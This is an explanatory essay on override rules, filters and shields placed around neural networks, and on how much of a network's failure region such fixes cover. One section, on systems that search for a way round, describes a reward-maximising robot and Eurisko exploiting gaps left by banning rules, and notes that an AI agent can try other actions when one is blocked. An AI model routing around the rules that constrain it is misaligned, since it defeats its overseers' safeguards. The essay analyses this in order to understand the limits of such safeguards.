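# Do rule-based fixes to a neural network prevent nearly identical failures?

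## What a rule layer is and what counts as a nearly identical case

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on examples. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, and the finished network turns an input (a photograph, a sentence, the readings of a sensor) into an output by arithmetic on those weights. Companies run these networks in email programs, chatbots and vehicles, and eventually someone finds an input that produces a plainly wrong output. The operator, meaning the company that runs the network, can then change the network itself, or leave it alone and add a rule layer, which is ordinary code around the network that intercepts the bad output and replaces it. The case that prompted the new code is the known failure, and unreported inputs that closely resemble it are its near variants. Both "resemble" and "fix" have several meanings,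 so we need more precise terms to discuss whether a fix for the known failure also fixes its near variants.

### No line to correct

Sotoudeh and Thakur's *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses the example of SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 18 layers and 727,626 parameters, which labels one photograph of a fox squirrel "sea lion" with 99% confidence. In an ordinary program, an engineer would trace the error back to the statement that produced it. In SqueezeNet, the trace leads through a very long series of multiplications and additions, each arithmetically correct, and no single one represents "sea lion". In *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), a software-engineering lab also points out that a network, unlike a conventional program, has no failing line where a debugger can stop.

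The cause of a failure may be spread unevenly across a network. In *IRepair*, Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of toxic text in three small language models of 800 million to 1.6 billion parameters. They found that the most error-prone fifth of the layers had 773% more error density than the rest. That narrows the search, but a fifth of the layers in a model of that size still contains more than a hundred million weights. The errors were also dispersed enough that Imtiaz and colleagues designed their method to reselect its target layers during the repair.

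Even if an engineer finds a weight worth changing, the change can affect inputs the engineer didn't intend to fix. Sotoudeh and Thakur show this with a toy network that has one input and three internal nodes. Its output, drawn as a graph, is a chain of straight segments, one of which runs from input 1 to input 2. Changing a single weight from 1 to 2 changes the slope of that segment, which may be what the engineer wanted, but it also moves the segment's left end from 1 to 0.5, so inputs between 0.5 and 1 get different outputs too. In larger networks the effect can spread much further. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, note that changing one weight can alter a network's output across its whole range of inputs.

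### Why operators write code instead of retraining

The usual way to change a network is to retrain it with the bad cases added and correctly labelled. Sotoudeh and Thakur say this takes days or weeks for SqueezeNet, a small network by present standards, and that the original training data may be private, deleted or lost. Vendors of large language models do not rebuild them for each complaint. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) gives once or twice a year as the typical frequency of major releases. Releases may come faster than that now, but a customer with a bad output would still rather not wait for the next one.

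Retraining a model can take a lot of human labour. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar and Garcia (2024) interviewed engineers who keep machine-learning systems running. One engineer's model, which picks out the names of people and places in text, kept misdetecting the president of Egypt, whose name has many spellings. A proper repair would have meant relabelling all the training data ("that's so much work", the engineer said), so the engineer wrote a rule for the name instead. Another engineer's team found filters more effective than trying to retrain a chatbot to say the right thing, and the filters kept some version of the model in service with little downtime.

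Another worry about retraining is that it will break something else. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined negative flips, which are questions that the old version of a model answered correctly and the new version gets wrong, in five pairs of openly available language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the old versions had between 43 and 125 usable correct solutions, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of those problems in each pair. *MUSCLE* (2024) reported negative flips above 60% in the worst case, and found them more common where the new model was only slightly better than the old. The counts were high on tasks such as summarising a dialogue, where a continuous score registers even a small drop. These figures come from whole version updates, a much larger intervention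 than retraining on a handful of bad cases, so they help explain the worry but are a weaker guide to the risk of a small repair. Even a small repair has no guarantee, though, and Fu and Li point out that retraining may leave the known failure in place and introduce new ones.

A rule looks safer because it leaves the underlying network unchanged, so deleting the rule restores the previous system exactly. In practice, operators may be afraid to delete it. An engineer interviewed by Shankar and Garcia reported that filters stayed in place even after the models had improved, because removing them might cause failures nobody could foresee.

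### The override rule

Katz (2020), in *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling*, gives the definition that the rest of the discussion needs. An override rule is a triple ⟨P, Q, α⟩. P is a condition on the network's input, Q is a condition on the network's output, and α is the action to take instead. P and Q together are the trigger. Write N for the network, x for an input and W for the wrapped system, that is, the network with the rule around it. Then:

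```
W(x) = α       if P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold
W(x) = N(x)    otherwise
```

If either condition is set to "true", only the other one matters. Some rules need both conditions. For example, DeepRM is a network that schedules computing jobs, and the code around it replaces the network's choice with "pass" when the network picks a job (the output) that is not in the queue (the input).

Katz illustrates the definition with a very small network. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and chooses between two actions, y1 and y2, by scoring each and picking the action with the higher score. At the input (1, 0), the scores are 1 for y1 and 0 for y2, so the network picks y1. At (0, 1), they are 0 and 3, so it picks y2. Suppose the operator wants y2 at (1, 0) instead.

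The narrowest rule would match only that input, with P set to "x1 = 1 and x2 = 0", Q set to "true" and α set to y2. Katz's own rule has the same Q and α but a wider P, "x1 > 0 and x2 < x1". Both rules correct the known failure, but only Katz's also applies to nearby inputs.

| Input (x1, x2) | Rule that matches (1, 0) exactly | Katz's rule |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | fires | fires |
| (1.01, 0) | does not fire | fires |
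| (0.9, 0.1) | does not fire | fires |
| (2, 1) | does not fire | fires |
| (100, −50) | does not fire | fires |
| (1, 1) | does not fire | does not fire |
| (0, 1) | does not fire | does not fire |

Katz's rule gives y2 for every input closer than about 0.71 to the known failure at (1, 0), because the nearest input where it stops firing is that far away, on the line x2 = x1. The exact rule applies only at (1, 0) itself. The scores of such a network change without jumps as the input changes. Since y1 leads by 1 at (1, 0), it must still lead at inputs very close by, and the exact rule leaves the unwanted action in place at those inputs.

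That alone does not make the wide rule better, because it also fires at (100, −50), which few people would call a neighbour of (1, 0). If the network correctly chose y1 there, the rule replaces a good output with a bad one. The definition determines when a rule fires, but whether it should fire depends on what the operator wants at each input, and the operator has examined only one.

The output condition, Q, can stop a rule from applying. If Q in Katz's rule were "y2 is above 10", the rule would not apply at (1, 0), where y2 is 0.

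A rule layer usually holds many rules, because operators keep finding bad outputs after release, and rules that each looked harmless to their authors can conflict. Katz imagines a colleague who worries that the network will choose y2 forever and adds a rule that forbids y2 after three y2 outputs in a row. Rules in his version of the system block actions. If the input (2, 1) keeps repeating, eventually one rule blocks y1 while the other blocks y2, and the system has no action left.

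### Looks and causes, inputs and outputs

The rule for the Egyptian president is an instance rule because its trigger describes what the known failure looked like. The engineer compared strings of letters and counted any text similar enough to the president's name as a match. The rule also uses an input condition, since it checks the text that goes into the model. It may well catch a spelling that nobody has reported, but it won't help with another head of state whose name has just as many spellings, even though the model's weakness could be the same.

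A property rule checks an output for the property that makes it wrong, whatever the input. In an example from Shankar and Garcia's chatbot engineer, customers ask when a business is open, and the language model may suggest a reply such as "9 am" although it has no information about the opening hours. The team's filter withholds any suggested reply in which it finds a time of day. However the customer phrases the question, the filter works as long as it recognises the time in the reply.

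That filter relies on an output condition, and Gmail has a better-known example. According to Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’*, a Reuters story from 2018, a Google scientist typed that he was meeting an investor next week, and Gmail's Smart Compose feature suggested "Do you want to meet him?" The team tried several workarounds, found none good enough, and banned gendered pronouns from the suggestions. An instance rule would have been triggered by the word "investor". The ban prevents the same error just as well for engineers, soldiers and nurses, but it also removes "him" when the email has made clear that the person is a man.

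Instance rules often have input conditions and property rules often have output conditions, but not always. A filter that blocks one exact offensive sentence, for example, is an instance rule with an output condition. The trigger of a property rule is often only a stand-in for the property. A time of day in a reply is a sign, but not proof, that the chatbot has made something up.

### Three senses of "nearly identical"

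Engineers who work on images mostly use "nearly identical" to mean close in form, with only a few pixels changed, or in text a few letters or words. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a network that reads handwritten digits with 96.5% accuracy, which drops to 20% when fog covers the images. A continuous line of images, with gradually increasing fog, connects a clear digit to its foggy copy. An operator who has seen one misread image on that line would want the fix to hold for the others. Closeness in form is useful because a computer can measure it.

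Two inputs can also have the same meaning but share almost no words. "When do you open?" and "I'd like to drop by before work, is anyone there at eight?" call for the same information, but a rule that looks for the word "open" matches only the first. Conversely, "Are you open on Sunday?" and "Are you open on Monday?" differ by one word but may need opposite answers, so a rule that covers all similarly worded inputs will sometimes cover ones it shouldn't.

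Sameness of situation is a looser standard still. Sotoudeh and Thakur give the example of a network that advises an aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft approaches. They want it never to advise a turn towards an intruder within a certain distance. Two encounters can differ in speed, angle and position so much that their inputs are numerically far apart, but they are still the same case for a pilot if the network advises turning into a nearby aircraft in both.

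A claim that a fix covers "similar cases" is therefore vague unless the person making it specifies the kind of similarity. The string-similarity rule for the president's name, for example, may work very well on variants in form but fail completely on variants in situation.

### Coverage and side effects

Sotoudeh and Thakur set three separate requirements for a repaired network, apart from speed. It should be correct on the inputs that prompted the repair, correct on similar inputs, and unchanged on dissimilar ones. The same requirements can be applied to a rule layer, and they lead to two measures.

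Coverage is the share of failing near variants that the fix corrects. Near variants that the network already got right do not count. If an operator tests the network on 50 paraphrases of a prompt it failed on, the network fails on 40 of them, and the new rule corrects 10 of those 40, coverage is 25%.

Side effects are outputs that were correct before the fix and that the fix changes. Fu and Li use a narrower definition for repaired networks, which requires that a repair not turn correct behaviour into incorrect behaviour. The broader definition suits rule layers better because many rules withhold an output. If a rule stops Gmail from suggesting "him" where "him" would have been correct, the blank is not exactly an error, but the user has lost a useful suggestion.

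Judging a rule takes both numbers, because a rule that withholds every output stops every failure but makes the product useless, and one that matches only (1, 0) has no side effects but covers no variants. Published figures often measure something else, such as how often the rule fires. Gmail's product manager, Paul Lambert, said that the pronoun ban affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which Smart Compose would propose something. Side effects can't be more frequent than that, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked pronouns were wrong, or how many wrong guesses about gender got through in other words, such as "policeman".

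Both measures should be taken on cases that played no part in writing the rule. Whoever writes a trigger adjusts it until it catches the known failures and spares the known good outputs, so success on those cases doesn't show how the rule will do on new ones. For example, the exact rule for (1, 0) scores one out of one on the case it came from. Arif and colleagues used separate test cases for a different kind of patch, a short learned prefix that goes in front of every input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They tested it on prompts they had kept out of training, and then on a separate collection of prompts. One engineer told Shankar and Garcia that three people on the team go through the failed predictions every week, after which analysts collect more data similar to each. Operators could use such data to measure a rule's coverage, as long as nobody consults it while writing the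 rule. To measure side effects, they would need another sample, drawn from ordinary use, because that is where the correct outputs are.

People who know ordinary software tend to expect a fixed bug to stay fixed, and they may expect the same of a network with a rule layer. One can test this expectation after an operator writes an override rule for a known failure. The test measures what share of the failing near variants in form, meaning and situation the rule corrects, and how many correct outputs it changes.

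## Which inputs a rule can cover, in theory

When an input doesn't trigger an override rule, the wrapped system returns the network's own output, including any mistakes. A rule can therefore correct a near variant of a known failure only if that variant also triggers it.

### The coverage formula

Write F for the set of failing near variants, T for the set of inputs that fire the rule, and w for weight, meaning how much of the product's use falls on a set of inputs. If all the near variants are equally likely, weight is just a count. Suppose also that the replacement output α is right for every failing variant that fires the rule. Then:

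```
coverage = w(F ∩ T) / w(F)
```

The numerator is the weight of the failing variants inside the trigger, and the denominator is the weight of all failing variants. If α is also wrong on some of the failing variants inside the trigger, for example because the rule replaces one wrong label with another, true coverage is lower than the fraction. Side effects occur on inputs inside the trigger where the network was right and α differs from its output.

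Retraining a network on one misread photograph of a squirrel may also change its output on other squirrel photographs, for better or worse. A rule changes the output only on inputs that meet its trigger condition, which somebody has to write. Conditions that check the network's output are a partial exception because they rely on the network's own classifications. A rule that checks for the label "sea lion" fires on every picture the network gives that label, including pictures that whoever wrote the rule didn't anticipate.

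### Narrow and broad triggers

In an invented example, a network gets 960 of 1,000 equally likely inputs right and 40 wrong, and all 1,000 are similar to a known failure. A narrow rule would catch 5 of the failures and change no correct outputs. A broad rule would catch 38 but also change 200 correct outputs. The last column of the table counts every changed correct output as bad.

| | Failures corrected | Coverage | Correct outputs changed | Bad outputs afterwards |
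|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 of 40 | 0% | 0 of 960 | 40 |
| Narrow rule | 5 of 40 | 12.5% | 0 of 960 | 35 |
| Broad rule | 38 of 40 | 95% | 200 of 960 | 202 |

The broad rule prevents 33 more failures than the narrow one but spoils 200 more correct outputs. It makes the product five times worse if all bad outputs count equally, but operators don't usually weigh them equally. The broad rule is the better choice if a failure does more than about six times as much harm as a spoiled output. That may well be true when the failure is an insult and the spoiled output is a missing email suggestion. It's less likely for a car, where braking for no reason is also dangerous.

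The broad rule looks bad here mostly because failures are rare. It fires on 238 inputs, and only 38 of them (16%) are failures. Suppose the network got half of the 1,000 inputs wrong, and the rule still caught 95% of failures and changed the same 21% of correct outputs. It would then fix 475 failures and spoil about 104 correct outputs. So the value of a broad rule depends on how common failures are near the known one.

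*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the same trade-off between two kinds of unit in a network. A unit that responds only near one point is seldom wrong when it responds, but it misses most of what it should catch. A linear unit catches far more because it responds to every input in a certain direction, but it also responds too strongly to inputs unlike its training data.

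### Banning an output

The broadest rule against a bad output has no input condition: P is "true", Q is "the output is b", and α is anything other than b. This rule prevents every failure that consists of producing b, whether or not the input resembles the known failure. As a side effect, it also replaces b whenever b was right.

Some outputs are never right. DeepRM, the job scheduler, should never pick a job that isn't in the queue, so blocking that choice does no harm. But banning the label "sea lion" in SqueezeNet would correct the misclassified squirrel and make the network mislabel every real sea lion.

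A ban on one output also doesn't ensure that the replacement is correct. In Katz's system, when a rule blocks the highest-scoring output, the system takes the one with the next-highest score. For the squirrel, that might be "otter". The ban prevents every case of calling a squirrel a sea lion, but it may do little to reduce squirrel misclassifications overall, which is what the user cares about.

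The code must also recognise b. That is trivial with a fixed list of labels, but a language model can word one false claim in countless ways. A regular expression, a pattern that code matches against text, catches the wordings that fit it, and we can find out what share that is only by experiment.

### Why failures have failing neighbours

We saw that in Katz's two-input network, an action with a clear lead at one input also leads at inputs very close by. This is true of any network whose scores change without jumps, but we can't tell from it how far the region of failing inputs extends or whether anyone will ever send an input from that region. Most of what researchers know about this comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

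Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that networks classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. They succeeded with every image and network they tested, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. Random noise did far less damage. On handwritten digits, chosen changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero, but noise about sixteen times larger left about half the digits correctly classified, even though they were hardly readable. They described the failures as "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds.

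Goodfellow and colleagues found that those pockets are not tiny and isolated, so a rule that matches a known failure exactly can miss many failing neighbours. They explain this by the sums inside a network. Suppose a score adds up 1,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size 0.1. Shifting every input by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score increases the total by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1. That can be enough to change which label scores highest, even though no single input has changed noticeably. The effect depends on the direction of the shift, and many slightly different directions work nearly as well. When they moved an image further and further along one such direction, the network kept giving the wrong label over a wide stretch.

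Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many perpendicular directions of change to an image lead to failure. For a simple network that reads handwritten digits of 784 pixels, they found about 44 per image on average, and 99% of random mixtures of those directions, at a fixed size, also fooled the network. For a convolutional network, a type more commonly used for images, they found about 15 directions, and 80% of the mixtures fooled it. A rule written for one exact failing image would leave a large connected region of failures untouched.

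These are failures that somebody went looking for, and a typical operator logs failures that just happened. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect the two. They consider the error set, meaning all the inputs that a network gets wrong, and assume that a little noise does not change what the right answer is. Near a correctly classified image, the border of the error set looks roughly flat, as it would for a model with a single linear boundary. (Many networks are in fact linear within each of a great many small regions.) If the border is flat, the distance d from the image to the nearest error follows from the error rate μ under random noise of size σ per pixel value:

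```
d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)
```

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and for an error rate of 1% it equals about −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore about 0.23 from the original image. Each of the small colour images that Ford and colleagues used consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.54 from the original. A network that fails on only 1 in 100 noisy copies thus has an error at less than a twentieth of that distance. Ford and colleagues compared the formula with several real networks and found that it was close for most images. In slices through the space of images, they also found that an error from random noise and an error from a deliberate search lay in the same connected region.

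A known failure lies on the wrong side of the border. Because the border is flat, a little random noise is as likely to push the input away from it as towards it. At least half of the slightly noisy copies should therefore fail too, and a rule that matches only the exact original input corrects none of them.

The border isn't flat everywhere. Ford and colleagues show slices where its shape is more complicated, and one specially trained digit reader that doesn't fit the pattern. But part of the result holds for any shape, because the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem of geometry, implies that no border keeps the typical noisy image farther from an error than a flat one with the same error rate. With a 1% error rate and σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, no matter how the network works.

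Ordinary processing can also produce nearly identical inputs on which a network fails. Ford and colleagues tested a network that was right on 57% of heavily noisy images, but on 10% of copies of such images that had been saved as compressed files. Its answer for one picture went from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%, though a person would struggle to see any difference between the two versions.

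Still, many failing neighbours are inputs that no ordinary user would send. For *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) built a visual task in which they knew the true border between the classes and could train on practically unlimited data. Ordinary errors lay close to that border, on images that people also found harder. Adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere, but 90% of them disappeared when the search was restricted to realistic images. Unrealistic neighbours have almost no weight in the coverage formula when ordinary people are sending ordinary photographs. If someone attacks the product, these neighbours may have most of the weight, and the same rule's coverage can fall sharply.

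Researchers do not agree on what causes adversarial examples, according to Gorton and Lewis (2025) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They propose that networks represent more features than they have room for, so the features overlap and interfere. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate that, for a standard network on the same kind of 3,072-number image, the inputs it confidently assigns to a class such as "cat" vary along about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary along 10 to 20. Each class's region therefore fills so much of the space of possible images that almost any image is close to every region. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 networks and found that those with lower-dimensional regions were harder to fool, but even the most robust were far from the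 human figure.

If they are right, the neighbours of a known failure can get many different wrong labels. A rule with the output condition "the label is sea lion" would miss the neighbours that the network labels as something else. All of this evidence is about images, and much of it comes from small pictures of handwritten digits. Text has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel, so the evidence is a weak guide to how often a paraphrase of a failed prompt also fails.

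### Kinds of failure nobody has logged

An operator also wants to know how many future failures will be unlike any in the log, since nobody has written rules for those. There is a simple estimate, which *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces to a 1953 paper by I. J. Good on his codebreaking work with Alan Turing. Sort the logged failures into kinds and count the kinds that occur exactly once:

```
share of future failures in unseen kinds ≈ (kinds logged once) / (failures logged)
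```

Suppose an operator has logged 200 failures, and 60 kinds of failure appear only once. Then about 60/200 = 30% of future failures will be of kinds that are not in the log, and 70% will be of known kinds. If the operator's rules cover half of each known kind, they will prevent about 35% of future failures. Rules that covered every known kind completely would prevent about 70%.

The estimate treats each logged failure as if it had arrived last. A failure would then have been new to the operator only if its kind occurs once in the log, which is true of 60 of the 200 failures. *Forking* (2026), a paper on how language models overfit, gives the exact version. A kind with probability p has a chance of (1−p)ⁿ of being absent from n failures, so the expected total probability of the unseen kinds is the sum of p(1−p)ⁿ over all kinds. This sum equals the expected number of kinds that occur once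 in n+1 failures, divided by n+1.

Software testers also use the estimate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if random testing has found no errors, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next test finds one, because any error would count as a new kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the idea to machine learning by counting situations with fewer than a chosen number of examples, instead of only those with none. That version may suit rule-writers better, since one example is seldom enough to write a good trigger.

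With 200 failures, the estimate is rough. *STADS* (2018) cites a result that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/n, where n is the number of failures, so the typical error here is less than about 7 percentage points. A bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which holds for any mix of kinds, guarantees only that the estimate is within 36 points either way at 95% confidence. The operator would need a log of more than 10,000 failures to bring that down to 5 points.

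Both figures assume that each logged failure is an independent draw from the same distribution as future failures, which is not true of real logs. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls the assumption of random, independent software failures questionable, since every copy of a system has the same defects. User reports also distort the estimate. If one embarrassing output spreads online and 100 more people report it, the log grows to 300 entries and the estimate falls from 30% to 20%, although the network is no better. The figures also depend on people continuing to use the system in the same way, because a new group of customers can cause new kinds of failure that no earlier log could have revealed.

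The estimate also depends on what the operator counts as a kind. The unseen share approaches 100% if every distinct wording is its own kind, because nearly all kinds then occur once, and it is zero if all wrong answers count as one kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the same statistic to text, notes that grouping by wording inflates the estimate because it counts paraphrases separately. Broader kinds lower the estimate but make it harder for a rule to cover half of each kind. A sensible kind is therefore a set of failures that one rule could plausibly catch.

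### When most failures are rare ones

In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, imagines a company that fixes its car's failures one at a time. The car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles, so a billion miles of testing yields about 1,000 surprises, and the engineers fix every kind they see.

If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, testing turns up each kind about ten times. With luck, the engineers fix them all. But if there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the same testing turns up only about 1% of them. Fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

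Before the fixes, the two cars have the same failure rate but very different logs. With 100 kinds, hardly any logged surprise is the only one of its kind, so the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 99% of the 1,000 logged surprises are the only ones of their kind, so the estimate is about 99%. If we assume each fix covers only half of its kind, the first car improves to 2 million miles between surprises and the second to about 1.005 million.

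Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when its many rare events together carry substantial weight. Koopman put a question mark after the phrase in 2018. In the later *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he argues that unusual situations are infinite for practical purposes, partly because ordinary things combine in new ways. For example, a car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then drive on once it's safe, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding up the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Training data may contain many poles, people and stop signs and still lack that distinction. For Koopman, the practical question is whether companies can catch enough cases to make the remaining risk acceptable.

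Real products probably lie between the two imaginary cars, with some common failures and a long tail of rare ones. The first few rules then help a lot, and later ones help less and less. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, describes the same pattern in a self-driving project that fixes each problem as it arises. A property rule can do better because one trigger may cover thousands of rare cases that look nothing alike. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) similarly recommends using the situations a car has already met to work out whole classes of unusual ones. It adds that the car also needs a way to detect surprises.

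### Systems that search for a way round

The discussion so far has assumed that the set of failures stays the same while the operator writes rules. The AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has a more pessimistic argument, known as "nearest unblocked strategy", about systems that choose actions to maximise a reward. In his example, a cleaning robot rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase. Its designers add the rule "don't break any white vases", and on the next run it breaks a blue one. They ban that too, and it breaks a red one.

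Suppose the robot is scored only on the time it saves. Rushing past the white vase saves 30 seconds, rushing past the blue one saves 29, and careful cleaning saves nothing. If a rule forbids rushing past the white vase, the best remaining plan is to rush past the blue one. The robot tried the original behaviour because it scored well, and similar behaviours probably score nearly as well, so the search for a high score leads to them next.

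The organisers of a naval wargame had a similar problem in the early 1980s, when Douglas Lenat entered fleets designed with his program Eurisko. The rules let damaged warships trade places with the fuel ships in the rear. Eurisko's design used warships as the fuel ships, so fresh warships could replace damaged ones mid-battle. The organisers changed the rules to slow the exchange. According to Lenat, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole involved a ship that sank itself when damaged so it wouldn't slow the fleet.

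For such a system, coverage can be very misleading. A rule may block 95% of the harmful actions and still prevent no harm, because the system picks its next action from the remaining 5%. A better rule for the robot would ban breaking anything, but the designers would have to think of that rule, and of any other harmful actions that would still score well under it.

The argument does not carry over to a passive classifier, meaning a network that only receives an input and returns a label. SqueezeNet is not optimizing to get its answers past the rule, so blocking "sea lion" does not start a search for another way to mislabel the squirrel. The rule also doesn't affect which photographs arrive later. If the trigger covers 95% of the failing variants by weight, and the replacement output is right, the rule prevents 95% of those failures. Any similar failure that appears after the fix would have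 happened without it.

That changes once something in or around the product does search for gaps in the rules. An attacker can try one wording after another until the filter lets one through. An AI agent that sees its action blocked can try a different one. Katz also mentions controllers that keep learning while in use. If such a controller's reward depends on what happens after the rule layer has acted, training can steer the network towards whatever the rules fail to block.

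## Rules and patches whose coverage can be proved

### The DeepRM rule

The strongest case for an override rule comes from DeepRM, a job scheduler that divides a computer system's processors and memory among waiting jobs. Whenever DeepRM selects a job that doesn't exist, the rule replaces that choice with "pass", which means starting nothing and waiting for running jobs to finish.

The version that Katz later wrote, which has a queue of five slots, shows why the rule stops every instance of this failure. Each slot is either full or empty, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible queues. The network has six possible outputs (one for each slot, plus "pass"), which makes 32 × 6 = 192 combinations of queue and output. The network picks an empty slot in 80 of those combinations, and the rule fires in exactly those 80. Coverage is therefore 100%, whatever causes the network to pick an empty slot. The rule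 has no side effects, since picking an empty slot is never correct.

The proof is this short because the code already has the facts that define the failure. The queue is a list in the computer's memory, so the rule can look up whether slot 4 is empty. SqueezeNet has no stored record of whether a picture shows a squirrel, so a rule against labelling squirrels as sea lions would need something that can recognise squirrels, which is the task the network failed.

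The proof also doesn't show how good the replacement is. Suppose slot 4 is empty, slot 2 holds a job that could start now, and the network scores slot 4 highest and slot 2 second. DeepRM's own rule starts no job, so the job in slot 2 waits unnecessarily. Katz's version blocks the empty slots and takes the remaining choice that the network scores highest, so the job starts. Neither version helps when the network makes a poor choice between two real jobs. Researchers found other unwanted behaviours in DeepRM after its release, and Katz writes that dealing with them might take more rules.

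### Rules for behaviour over time

Some failures only show up over many steps. Custard, a neural network that sets how fast a computer sends data over a connection, may settle on a low speed and never test whether the connection could carry more. If the network's inputs and outputs stay the same for ten rounds, Katz's rule blocks the repeated output once, which forces the network to choose a different one.

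This rule has much weaker coverage than DeepRM's, because the code checks whether the readings are exactly equal. Katz chose that check for simplicity, and suggests that a practical version should fire only when conditions are both steady and good. A connection whose delay varies between 20.1 and 20.2 milliseconds is steady in practice, but it would never trigger the exact rule. Even when the rule does fire, the network's next choice could be an even lower speed. Katz also mentions blocking an output at random with a very low probability. This eventually interrupts any repeated choice, whatever the readings are, but it will sometimes interrupt a good one.

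Ashrov and Katz (2023), in *Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override Rules*, tried override rules on two more systems. Aurora also controls sending speed. After each short interval, its network receives statistics on the data just sent and picks a speed for the next interval. Turtlebot3 is a small robot that drives to a target without a map, using lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Ashrov and Katz report that their rules enforced various safety goals in both systems. They conclude that the approach can be applied to current deep-learning projects, which is a weaker result than measured coverage. Katz's evaluation on DeepRM and Custard consists of working code for the rules, with no count of failures before and after the rules were added.

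Aurora outputs a number rather than a choice from a list, so a rule that blocked one bad speed would achieve nothing, because the network could output a speed a tiny fraction higher. A useful rule has to block a whole range, and the framework behind these case studies allows that. For example, one rule can request a value of at least 5 while another forbids values of 7 or more, and a program called a constraint solver then finds a value that satisfies both, such as 6.

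The original framework also made overrides difficult because its rules respond to events from earlier time steps, while an override has to change the network's decision in the same step. Ashrov and Katz could work around this only with improvised code, so they added a new kind of rule, the "modifier scenario".

As the rules multiply, it also becomes hard to know how they interact. Katz points out that when rules are arbitrary pieces of code, it may be unclear which takes precedence if several apply, or whether their order matters. Two of his rules, as we saw, together blocked both of a network's actions. He proposes running a verification program each time someone adds a rule. If some sequence of inputs would leave the system with no action, the program returns that sequence, and the engineer can change the rules and check again. If the program proves that no such sequence exists, the rules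 will always leave the system an available action, but they could still miss most of the failures they were written for.

### Shields

Engineers usually write override rules after seeing a failure. A shield is a set of override rules that a program works out in advance from a written requirement. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, developed shields for systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres, with a controller that opens and closes the inflow valve. They build the shield in four steps:

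1. **Write the requirement.** The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds after opening, and stay closed for at least three seconds after closing. An engineer writes this in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events.
2. **Model the surroundings.** Water leaves the tank at 0 to 1 litre per second. It enters at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and not at all when it is closed. The model only needs these ranges, not exact behaviour.
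3. **Find the safe states.** A program treats the problem as a game in which the controller chooses valve settings and an opponent chooses the flows. It works out from which states the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the opponent does within those ranges. For the tank, the game has 602 states.
4. **Override.** At each moment, the shield checks whether the controller's chosen action is certain to lead to a safe state. If it is, the action goes ahead. If not, the shield substitutes one that is.

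The finished shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If the valve opens at 93 litres, it has to stay open for three seconds, so the level could reach 93 + 3 × 2 = 99. From 94 it could reach 100, which breaks the requirement. Likewise, closing the valve at 4 litres leaves at least 1 litre after three seconds, but closing it at 3 could empty the tank. An engineer who had seen one overflow might write a rule that closes the valve at 99 litres. That rule would act too late if the valve had opened a second earlier, because the valve couldn't close yet.

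Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shielded system never breaks the requirement as long as its real surroundings behave as the model allows. The proof does not depend on how the network works or how well it has learned. So coverage is 100% for violations of the written requirement, including kinds nobody has seen before. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, meaning it forbids an action only if the model allows some sequence of events in which that action leads to a violation. It will still block some harmless actions. If the tank holds 94 litres and both flows are 1 litre per second, opening the valve would leave the level unchanged, but the shield blocks it because it has to allow for the worst case.

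But the model can be wrong. If a surge in the pipes raised the inflow to 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The proof does not cover this, because the controller wins the game in step 3 whenever any behaviour falls outside the model.

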